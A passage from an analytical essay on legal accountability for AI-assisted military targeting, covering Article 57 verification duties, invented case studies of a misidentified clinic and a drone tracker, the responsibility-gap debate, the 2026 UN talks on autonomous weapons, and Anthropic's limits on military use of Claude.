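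In deliberate targeting, staff may complete most of the work weeks before the attack, but forces finish identifying the individual target just before they fire. Danish and Norwegian manuals therefore require forces to verify a target even if it is on an approved list. Norway's manual also requires them to identify a person again if they lose sight of him. If the same principle applied to a drone, each re-acquisition of the target would count as a new identification, but software would make it instead of a person.

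Sari uses two weapons to show how far a machine can take over these steps. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, circles over an area, searches for radar signals and compares each one with a library of hostile air-defence radars. It dives on a matching source and breaks off if the radar goes silent. People have decided beforehand that such radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be. The weapon picks out the individual target, and its match comes close to the legal test because the signal identifies the object as a hostile radar.

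Sari's other example is based on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises types of target by their appearance. He imagines a crew sending it to search for artillery and air-defence vehicles whose positions nobody knows. Appearance is only a proxy for the facts that matter legally, so a match is weaker evidence than the radar signal that the Harpy detects.

For weapons that find their own targets, Sari concludes, nobody can finish verification at the moment of activation, because no particular target exists yet. Nobody can finish the proportionality assessment either, since the expected civilian harm depends on where the target turns out to be. He sees three ways to deal with this:

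- The weapon sends its data to a human, who makes the assessment. This slows the attack.
- The weapon makes the assessment. Current software is not good enough for proportionality.
- The weapon breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This severely limits its military use.

The Red Cross, by contrast, holds that only humans may determine whether an attack is lawful, and that they must do so when they activate the weapon, for every strike it might carry out in the area and period of its use. Sari objects that a user cannot classify a target that does not exist yet. He argues that the Red Cross position, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the Red Cross itself does not claim. He finds nothing in Article 57 that reserves the four steps for humans. In his view, a machine may perform them if it does so well enough, but, other things being equal, humans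 must perform them where they feasibly can and would do so with more confidence.

Sari is convincing about the timing, but his dilemma leaves out a middle option. If an area is small and holds only military vehicles, a user can judge every possible target in advance by judging the area, though this is impossible in a town. Much of the Red Cross position therefore still holds as a case for tight limits on area, time and type of target, and Sari's low opinion of current software supports the same limits. Delegating a step also does not transfer the duty. A draft text from the UN talks, which Sari cites, provides that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines".

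### A clinic and a car

Two invented cases show how these duties divide among the people involved. In the clinic case, software proposes a three-storey building as a command post because the phones of two enemy officers were there at night. The officers were patients. The building has been a clinic for eight months, and a public health directory lists it. An analyst forwards the proposal, an approver clears it after three minutes, the commander puts the building on the strike list, and a pilot (the operator) bombs it.

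| Who | Knew | Controlled | Owed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | That the building's record was 14 months old | Which other sources to check | A search of sources within reach, such as the directory |
| Approver | The contents of the folder, and that 40 more were waiting | Whether to clear the proposal or send it back | A judgement on whether the evidence was good enough |
| Commander | That an audit had found one in five approved targets false | The pace and staffing of the checks, and the final decision | Checks with enough time and information to work |
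| Operator | The coordinates and the label "command post" | The release of the bomb | To abort on seeing signs of a clinic |
| Developer | From trials, that hospital visits confuse the software | The training data and the warnings to the army | Accurate test results |
| State | All that its staff knew, spread over several offices | Purchasing, training and review | Lawful conduct by its forces, and compensation for breaches |

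Nobody in this case knew that the building was a clinic, and the pilot saw only a roof. The analyst probably breached the duty to verify, because searching the directory would have taken a minute. The approver's share of the blame depends on who set the pace. The commander set it, had the audit, and had no urgent reason to strike a fixed building that week. Longer checks were therefore feasible, so the commander probably breached Article 57 too.

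Whether Article 57 applies to a person depends largely on how much discretion they have. At the conference that drafted it, Switzerland and Austria argued that only high commands could carry out these duties. The British manual now extends them down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, as long as he has some say in how the attack is carried out. A company's engineers neither plan nor decide on a strike, so their duties come mainly from their contract and national law. Telling the army about the failed trials was the most useful thing they could do, because the army could not correct for the fault if the engineers hid the results.

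In the car case, an operator marks a military lorry on a road, and an approver watching the same video agrees that it is military. Jamming then cuts the link. A bridge hides the lorry for three seconds, and the tracker locks onto a family car instead.

The people closest to the strike did their work well. The analyst had warned that families used the road until the evening curfew. The operator and the approver were responsible for identifying the target correctly and aborting the strike if they could. They identified the lorry correctly, and once the link had failed, they did not know about the switch and could not stop the drone.

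The brigade commander had read trial results in which the drone re-acquired the wrong target one time in five, but still allowed it to re-acquire targets without a link to the operator, on any road at any hour. Banning such re-acquisition before the curfew, shortening the search or using a fibre-optic drone would each have reduced the danger. If any of these options was available, the commander probably failed to take feasible precautions. The developer had reported its trials accurately. The state shares the fault because the defence ministry had tested the drone only on an empty range.

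### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

A breach of Article 57 is not automatically a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) punishes people who intentionally direct attacks against civilians or civilian objects. Its general rule requires intent and knowledge, so the person must want a result or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A mistake about the facts is a defence if it rules out that state of mind. The approver who honestly mistook the clinic for a command post did not intend to attack a clinic, however careless the check was.

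The US attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows the effect of this rule, although it involved no AI. A gunship crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized, and fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital that seemed to fit the building's description. The attack killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 personnel but concluded that nobody had committed a war crime, because nobody had meant to strike a hospital.

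Lawyers dispute whether recklessness is enough to convict someone of attacking civilians. A reckless person knows of a substantial risk and takes it without justification. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo, and held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. ICC judges have been stricter. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a 2008 decision that requires direct intent for such crimes.

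The argument for including recklessness is that an army could otherwise use a process it knows is unreliable and never commit a crime, as long as everyone hopes it makes no mistakes. The argument against is that the ICC statute uses the word "intentionally", and judges should not widen a crime after the event. Every commander also takes some risks with civilian lives, so the court would need a clear idea of which risks are unjustified.

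Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, expects courts to move from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, asking what harm the users could foresee. She also expects more cases about omissions, because people who work with AI increasingly supervise it, and their most likely fault is failing to step in. In earlier work, summarised in the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, she traces the responsibility gap to how autonomy in targeting changes what the people involved can know.

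Bo extends her argument to decision-support systems. Programmers, data labellers, analysts and commanders each control part of the result, and the software influences what they choose. She thinks the potential for error is even greater than with autonomous weapons, because of the speed and scale of the work. That claim rests heavily on the anonymous accounts of Lavender. Her forecast about the courts is also untested, since by her account nobody had yet faced trial for a war crime committed with such a system.

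Known error rates blur the line between knowledge and risk. Let q be the share of approved targets that are false, and suppose that errors are independent. The chance that at least one of n strikes hits a false target is then:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 per cent, a single strike has a 1 per cent chance of hitting a false target, but 300 strikes have a 95 per cent chance of hitting at least one. A commander who orders all 300 knows that at least one will almost certainly hit a false target, but doesn't know which. A court that examined each attack separately would find only a 1 per cent risk, taken 300 times, while a court that looked at the whole campaign might find that the commander knew a false target would be hit. But by that reasoning any large campaign would be a crime, with or without AI. A better test is how high the error rate was and whether the commander could feasibly have lowered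 it.

### Commanders who did not fire

Under the rule called "command responsibility," a superior is criminally responsible for crimes by subordinates under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent, so the rule looks like a simple way to hold the commander criminally responsible in both invented cases.

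Command responsibility is hard to apply here because it requires a crime by a subordinate. The approver and the pilot in the clinic case made honest mistakes, so neither committed a war crime for which the commander could answer. The drone's operator did nothing wrong. Software cannot be the guilty subordinate, because it is not a person who can commit a crime.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, say the use of decision-support systems in Gaza opens a "dangerous accountability chasm". They reject strict liability, which would allow punishment without fault, and want judges to adapt command responsibility and the rules on accessories, which would still require proof of fault. But a court that stopped requiring a crime by a subordinate would be creating a new offence of negligent command, which is normally a task for the states that write the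 statute. Another idea is to presume that a commander who authorised high-risk software was reckless unless he proves otherwise, but the ICC statute gives the accused a right not to bear that burden.

A commander can also be responsible for his own order, even if no subordinate is guilty. With autonomous weapons, however, it may be unclear who acted. Bo takes from Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* the point that an unlawful attack caused by a system failure may not count as an act of the commander or user. The car case is easier on this point because the operator's strike command plainly began the attack, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the commander intended civilians to die.

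National law includes lesser charges that don't require intent to harm civilians, such as dereliction of duty or negligent killing. These charges look more realistic than a war-crimes trial for the commanders in both invented cases. But the army or state that made the mistake usually decides whether to bring them.

### The state and the review of its weapons

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders. Victims do not have to show which officer was at fault or what anyone intended. State responsibility therefore suits the clinic case, where the analyst knew the age of the record, the commander knew the error rate and the approver knew how little time there was. None of them knew all three facts, but the state is responsible for what all of them did. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* observes that legal scholars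 have nevertheless spent much of the debate on how to hold individuals responsible.

State responsibility has two limits. Article 57 is a duty to make an effort, so a state that did everything feasible has not breached it. Victims also have few places to bring a claim, because national courts generally grant foreign states immunity for acts of war, and the International Court of Justice can hear only cases between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. After the US Navy shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States there. The United States settled in 1996 and agreed to pay 61.8 million dollars to the victims' families, without admitting legal responsibility.

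Article 36 of the same protocol also requires states to determine, long before any strike, whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States is not bound by the article but has its own rules for legal reviews of weapons. Sari defines a weapon system as the weapon and the equipment it directly needs to function. Under that definition, the review covers the drone's tracking software, and lawyers in the car case could have asked for trials on a road with traffic.

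Software that proposes targets has no physical effect of its own and falls outside the usual definition of a weapon. It may still count as a "means or method of warfare", but a state that reads Article 36 of Additional Protocol I narrowly can use it without the legal review required for new weapons. This is odd because a fault in such software can affect thousands of strikes, compared with one for a fault in a single drone's tracker.

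Reviewers would also need a standard, but Bo points out that states have not agreed on what error rate makes an autonomous weapon unlawful by nature, whether 50 per cent, 70 per cent or some other figure. A rate measured on one set of data may not hold in the next war, and a software update can change it. Gaeta suggests that individuals who seriously violate the duty to review might be criminally responsible if the duty applies to them personally as well as to the state, though no court has tested this.

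### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than badly fitting rules. Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied a similar argument to weapons that choose their own targets. Put together, it runs:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person could foresee and control it.
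2. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its user could foresee or control.
3. So neither the maker nor the user is responsible for those things.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
5. So nobody is responsible.
6. It is wrong to wage war with a weapon if nobody can be responsible for the civilians it kills.

The conclusion is that nobody should use such weapons. Most replies concern foresight and control. People are often responsible for risks even when they could not foresee the exact outcome, as when someone lets a dog that has bitten before run loose in a park. The commander in the car case did not know the drone would hit this car, but knew that one in five re-acquisitions went wrong.

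Sparrow accepted that officers answer for the risk that ordinary weapons go astray, but thought that the more a machine makes its own choices, the less fair it is to blame the officer who sent it. This may be right for a machine with something like its own reasons for acting. But a tracker that steers to the best match in a picture is much closer to a stray shell, and trials can measure how often it fails. Sparrow's argument is stronger for a system that keeps learning after its trials, because the measured failure rate no longer describes it.

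The law professor Kevin Jon Heller, to whom Bo's article replies, accepts that the gap exists but denies that it is new. If a soldier attacks a vehicle he honestly mistakes for an enemy tank, or a normally reliable missile malfunctions, nobody is criminally responsible for the civilians killed. He thinks autonomous weapons are a concern only if they widen this gap, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

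Bo answers that one existing failing does not justify accepting another. She also doubts the comparison, because armies lack good statistics on human targeting errors and because human and machine errors increasingly cause each other. Heller is right that honest mistakes are not unique to AI, but his prediction that the gap will shrink depends on the statistics that Bo says are missing.

The claim that nobody may use a weapon if nobody can be blamed for the people it kills or injures is also open to challenge. Taken literally, it would rule out artillery, since even careful crews sometimes fire a faulty shell. A weaker, more plausible version would require that someone can be held responsible for the decision to use the weapon in a particular place, given what was known about its errors at the time. The commander in the car case meets that condition.

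"Meaningful human control", a phrase common in the debate on autonomous weapons, can be understood as an attempt to prevent the responsibility gap by making control a condition of using the weapon. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two requirements for such control. First, the system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts of the situation, so that it would change if there were good reason. Second, at least one person involved in designing or using the system has to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly hold them responsible for what it does.

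Pressing a button is not enough to meet either requirement. In the clinic case, the approver had a veto but could not have understood in three minutes why the software had chosen the building. In the car case, once the link failed, no fact about the family in the car could change the drone's course, so the drone no longer responded to human reasons. The commander understood the danger, so this case meets the second requirement but not the first. Bo cites critics who object that the phrase often treats control as belonging to either the human or the machine, when in practice many people and programs share it.

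### Whether proposals spread blame too thinly

Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes on mistakes in war generally, describe how a targeting process can leave no one to blame. The analyst feels that the commander forced an unrealistic estimate, the commander relied on what seemed to be good information, and everyone can blame a flaw in the folder. Software gives people something else to blame, and in the clinic case everyone involved could blame the score.

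Criminal responsibility for a wrongful strike is hard to establish because knowledge and power are divided among different people, not because many people are involved. A court can find several people responsible for one death. The combined knowledge of the developer, the analyst and the commander might establish recklessness, but criminal law does not add together what separate people knew to prove that one of them had a guilty mind. As a result, even when many people carefully approved a strike, several of them can be slightly at fault without any of them being criminally responsible.

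The people involved are usually easier to identify when AI tracks a target than when it proposes one, because one operator marked the vehicle and one commander allowed the attack, but they are not necessarily at fault. Bo cites studies of aviation accidents in which automated systems took over more of the flying while responsibility stayed with the pilot. The drone operator could become a scapegoat in the same way. In both invented cases, the best candidate for responsibility is the commander who set the conditions, either by fixing three minutes for each check or by allowing re-acquisition on any road.

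To reach that person, investigators need records of more than the final approval:

| Question | Record for a proposed target | Record for a tracked target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What did the software do? | Version, threshold, score, and the source and date of each piece of evidence | The operator's mark, each lost lock and each re-acquisition |
| What did the human check? | What the reviewer opened, for how long, and any doubts raised | The video before the mark, and whether the link worked afterwards |
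| Who set the conditions? | Orders on pace, staffing and accepted civilian harm | Orders on search time, place and use without a link |
| What did they know about errors? | Audit results, with the date on which each commander received them | Trial results, with the same dates |

An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft argues that records cannot solve the problem, because the law assumes that an attacker can state the factual basis for believing a target is military, and nobody can cross-examine an algorithm. This objection is strong if the only basis is a score, but weaker if the folder lists the phone signals, the lorries and the age of the building's record, because a court can then ask whether a reasonable officer would have relied on them. A US analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab is a record of this kind, since it shows that someone in the system knew the site had changed.

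The dates in the last row matter most for a charge of recklessness, which depends on what the commander was aware of. A rule that punishes commanders only for risks they knew about also gives them a reason not to order audits, since the results could make them aware of a risk. A "should have known" standard removes that reason, and so does a fixed duty to run audits and log who received the results.

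## Which rules cover each use

Most of the rules that governments have discussed for AI in war concern weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. These rules don't cover software that proposes targets to humans, and perhaps don't cover software that follows a target a human has chosen. The law of war applies to both uses but doesn't mention AI.

The rules have a clear gap for AI that proposes military targets. Whether they cover AI that follows a target after the strike command depends on whose rules apply. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets requirements for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, while the UN talks have moved towards excluding from their scope most weapons that follow a target a human chose.

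### The UN's description of an autonomous weapon

The main international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons there since 2017. From 2024 to 2026 its task was to agree on "elements of an instrument", or building blocks for possible rules, without deciding whether the rules would be binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted the elements by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

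The elements in a draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), began by describing an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon could meet this description even if an operator had set the target's parameters, or if it only damaged objects.

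By September 2026, the paragraph's wording had changed from "can" to "is capable of". Hours before the group adopted its report, the chair put on record how delegations should read it. He said that what matters is what a system can do, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. The group had considered but not adopted wording based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. The US directive, by contrast, goes by intended use rather than by what a system can do.

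The paragraph also excludes attacks on a specific target or group of targets that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. The chair's example of a group was a particular formation that those people had identified. The exclusion doesn't apply if they give the system only a category and it works out which objects in it to attack.

Software that proposes targets falls outside this description because it does not attack anything. Maven can identify and rank a building, which arguably amounts to selecting it, but a human then orders the strike. Maven also sends its strike requests to a unit whose members act on them, so it is hardly "functionally integrated" with the weapon. New Zealand's delegate took that phrase to mean that the parts work together to identify, select and engage targets.

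If an army connected Maven to a launcher and the combined system could fire without approval, the system would fit the description even if the army promised that a person would always approve each strike.

A drone that follows a marked vehicle fails the description for a different reason. It completes the attack without its operator, but the operator has already determined the specific target. Applied to cases from earlier sections, the chair's reading gives these results:

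| Case | Does the description cover it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maven proposes a building and a commander orders the strike | No | A human decides before the attack |
| A drone follows the vehicle its operator marked | No | A human determined the specific target |
| A drone attacks one of four tanks in a column its crew identified | Probably not | The crew determined the specific group |
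| A drone attacks any rocket launcher it finds in a valley | Yes | The crew chose only a category |
| A Patriot battery operates in manual mode | Yes, if capability alone decides | It can also fire automatically |
| A drone follows a marked vehicle but could also search for others of the same type | Unclear | Its capability suggests yes, the operator's choice of target suggests no |

### The dispute over the exclusion

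The last case in the table matters most for target tracking. Delegations argued over the exclusion for much of the final week, according to the transcripts of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Ireland's delegate called it a loophole and said that the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil, Pakistan and New Zealand had similar concerns.

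The earlier calculation for a lost vehicle supports Ireland's point, because the number of similar vehicles within reach ranged from almost none after two seconds in quiet country to more than 100 after a minute in a busy district. A literal reading would exclude the drone in both cases, because a human determined the specific target before the strike command.

Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack. Ireland and New Zealand supported the proposal. Germany was still studying it and thought it might need adjusting. The understanding the chair recorded on the last day contains no limit on time or distance.

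Bangladesh wanted to replace "specific group of targets" with "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to determine every target in the group. Under that wording, a crew could mark all four tanks in a column, but could not order an attack on the column and let the drone find the tanks. The Red Cross and several other delegations also preferred this wording. The chair kept the original word order and explained its meaning in the meeting instead. That explanation can help later negotiators, but it gives a developer or commander less guidance than wording in the text itself would.

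### What the elements ask for

The elements require human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risk during a weapon's development and use. People must be able to understand how the weapon works and what effects to expect. The elements also cover legal reviews and responsibility. Most of this would be useful for Maven or a tracking drone too. New Zealand asked that the exclusion not be read as exempting the excluded weapons from other relevant safeguards, but a government that wants to do as little as possible could point out that the elements are about autonomous weapons.

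The elements don't bind anyone. France and Portugal reminded the group that it was not negotiating a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, the chair dropped a paragraph that day because it used "shall", which some delegations rejected as treaty language. He thought "should" would have weakened duties that states already have. Austria regretted the loss of the paragraph, which had dealt with manufacturing among other things.

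Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that its references to human judgement and control create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. If other governments read it the same way, the text would change little, even for the weapons it covers.

In a working paper for the September session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended that a treaty prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and restrict the others to "military objectives by nature". These are objects that are military in themselves, such as a tank. A house used as a command post would not qualify, since it is a military objective only because of its use.

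The two Red Cross limits would prevent autonomous weapons from being used for judgements that planning software handles badly. Lavender marks people as suspected fighters, and Gospel reportedly recommends attacks on private homes. Both depend on information about whether someone belongs to an armed group or how a building is used, which a sensor usually can't detect. But the limits apply only to autonomous weapons, so an army could keep using software to list people and homes as targets as long as a human approved each strike.

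### The November 2026 conference

The parties to the convention met in November to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker mandate. Anews reports that over the next two years a group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, possibly a binding protocol to the convention. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible.

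Most states support a treaty, though counts differ because they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the elements, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of the convention's parties. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reports that around 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Voting for such a resolution does not commit a state to any particular text, so this support is wide but may be shallow.

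The convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision, however many others support it. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story carried by WFTV, reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia and that leading developers of such weapons, including the United States, want fewer restrictions. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

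Russia had given its reasons in September, when its delegate said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that he saw no convincing case for further restrictions, and that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. He accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Existing law does apply to these weapons, but states disagree about what it requires of someone who relies on a machine, so leaving the form of control to each state could produce very different safeguards.

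The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. Before the conference, Austria had warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not settle the questions the experts had left open. The new mandate goes somewhat further because it requires the experts to produce an instrument, but the states that opposed a binding instrument can still block it in 2028.

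Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would not need Russian or American consent, but a treaty without the main producers would have little effect on the weapons those producers build. If negotiators in any forum adopt the September description unchanged, even a binding treaty would not cover Maven, Lavender or most drones that follow a marked target.

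### Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude

A company can also restrict how armed forces use its software. Anthropic wanted to keep its language model Claude out of mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon would not accept the company's control over those uses. Hours before the bombing of Iran began on 28 February 2026, the Trump administration announced that it would ban Anthropic from government systems, The Decoder reports. The Pentagon had six months to phase out the company's tools.

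The military kept using Claude in the meantime. It was part of the Maven system that reportedly suggested hundreds of targets in Iran. Humans decided on the strikes, so this use was not in dispute. Anthropic and the diplomats in Geneva had therefore set much the same limit, on weapons that act without a human.

That line is reasonable if reviewers have the time and information to catch bad proposals, but bans on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance don't guarantee that they do. A supplier worried about false targets would need different terms, such as requiring staff to check each proposal against a source the model did not use. It would also need a way to find out whether staff complied, which is difficult on a classified network.

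Limits on language models have even less effect on target tracking, because the tracker on a small drone is a different and much smaller program.

The dispute also shows how weak a supplier's position can be during a war. According to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder, commanders depended so heavily on the system that the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the military to stop using it. One company's refusal also binds only that company, so a customer can buy from another. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the dispute.

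### Rules that reach target proposals

The Pentagon's directive probably doesn't cover planning software, but US doctrine still covers target proposals in its general targeting manual of 2018. A building proposed by software has to pass the same validation as one proposed by an analyst.

This approach has the advantage that nobody has to establish whether AI found the target. At Minab, a rule covering only targets found by AI might have missed the school, which people had put into the database. The weakness is that the manual makes vetting optional to save the intelligence agencies time. Staff wrote it when the number of analysts limited how many targets could be proposed, before language models could help produce proposals by the thousand.

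Several international declarations cover military AI more broadly than the weapons talks do. Blanchard and Bruun cite a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 and the "Blueprint for Action" from a September 2024 summit on responsible military AI as evidence that states accept two principles for both autonomous weapons and decision support. Armed forces must use the systems in accordance with international law, and humans can't transfer their responsibility to a machine.

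A US-led political declaration of November 2023 comes closer to addressing the problem of a reviewer with a long list of targets. It asks states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its limits and are less prone to automation bias. Such training might have helped the analyst who trusted a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo, but it does less for a reviewer who has 20 seconds per target and no other information to check. None of these documents is binding.

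A legal review before software enters service could do more, if the law requires one. Blanchard and Bruun report that the Red Cross argues Article 36 does. It classes decision-support software built into a weapon platform as a "means" of warfare and software that influences how forces use their weapons as a "method", and says both need review. States have not yet addressed the question systematically. If they accepted the Red Cross view, lawyers could examine Maven as well as a drone's tracker, and could ask for error rates in cities as well as on test ranges.

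### Where states could deal with decision support

No international forum is dedicated to rules for decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun set out three options. States could add these systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for them, or take no specific approach. They think the similarities and differences between the two kinds of system could justify any of the three, and that the choice will depend on what governments and institutions are willing to do.

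Adding decision support to the weapons talks would save time and money. Delegates have spent more than a decade on how people work with automated systems, and they already know the legal questions. Some of the measures they have discussed would fit both uses, such as a clear chain of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents. They could also deal with systems like Patriot that operators can switch between the two categories.

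Blanchard and Bruun see two drawbacks to adding decision support to the weapons talks. The talks have mostly avoided singling out AI, because a weapon can be autonomous without it, so they might neglect problems specific to AI and its data. Decision support also has a much wider range of uses, which could dilute the discussion. The November outcome adds a practical difficulty. The experts have two years to produce an instrument by consensus, and a second subject would give any government that dislikes binding rules another reason to say the work isn't finished.

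A separate process for AI that proposes targets could start from the question that matters most for it, which is how far a human may rely on a machine's output when making a legal judgement. Blanchard and Bruun note that this question has not featured strongly in the weapons debate. Delegates could also consider the surveillance that supplies these systems with data, which raises human-rights issues outside the law of war, and learn from rules for AI in medicine and policing. However, the weapons talks took ten years to produce a non-binding text, and a new forum would first have to agree which of the many programs in a headquarters it covers. Armed forces can demonstrate a weapon on a range, but they classify much of what delegates would need to know about these programs.

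There is a serious case for taking no approach specific to AI. The duty to verify a target is the same whether an analyst, an informer or a program proposed it. Governments could concentrate on enforcing that duty, for instance by requiring a recent independent check of every planned target. Such a rule would have applied to the school in Minab regardless of Maven's part in the strike, and it would not become outdated when armies replace their software. The main weakness of this approach is that existing law leaves disagreements about how much certainty an attacker needs and whether planning software requires a legal review, and these disagreements matter more when targets are proposed faster.

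States could start with a general rule on checking planned targets, because it doesn't require them to define AI. Armies would still need to test the software, because an analyst checking one building at a time can't work out how often it produces false targets. An army needs that rate to decide how many reviewers to assign.

None of the three options deals with target tracking, because Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons with decision support, and a drone that follows a marked vehicle is neither. The Geneva talks are the obvious place to address tracking, since the September paragraph already explicitly excludes it. Negotiators could keep the exclusion while a drone stays on its marked target, and end it once the software has searched for longer, or over a wider area, than the operator's last look at the scene can justify. The US directive already limits the time and area of an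 attack in this way. Brazil's proposal would have added a similar idea to the UN text, and its supporters have until 2028 to try again under the new mandate.
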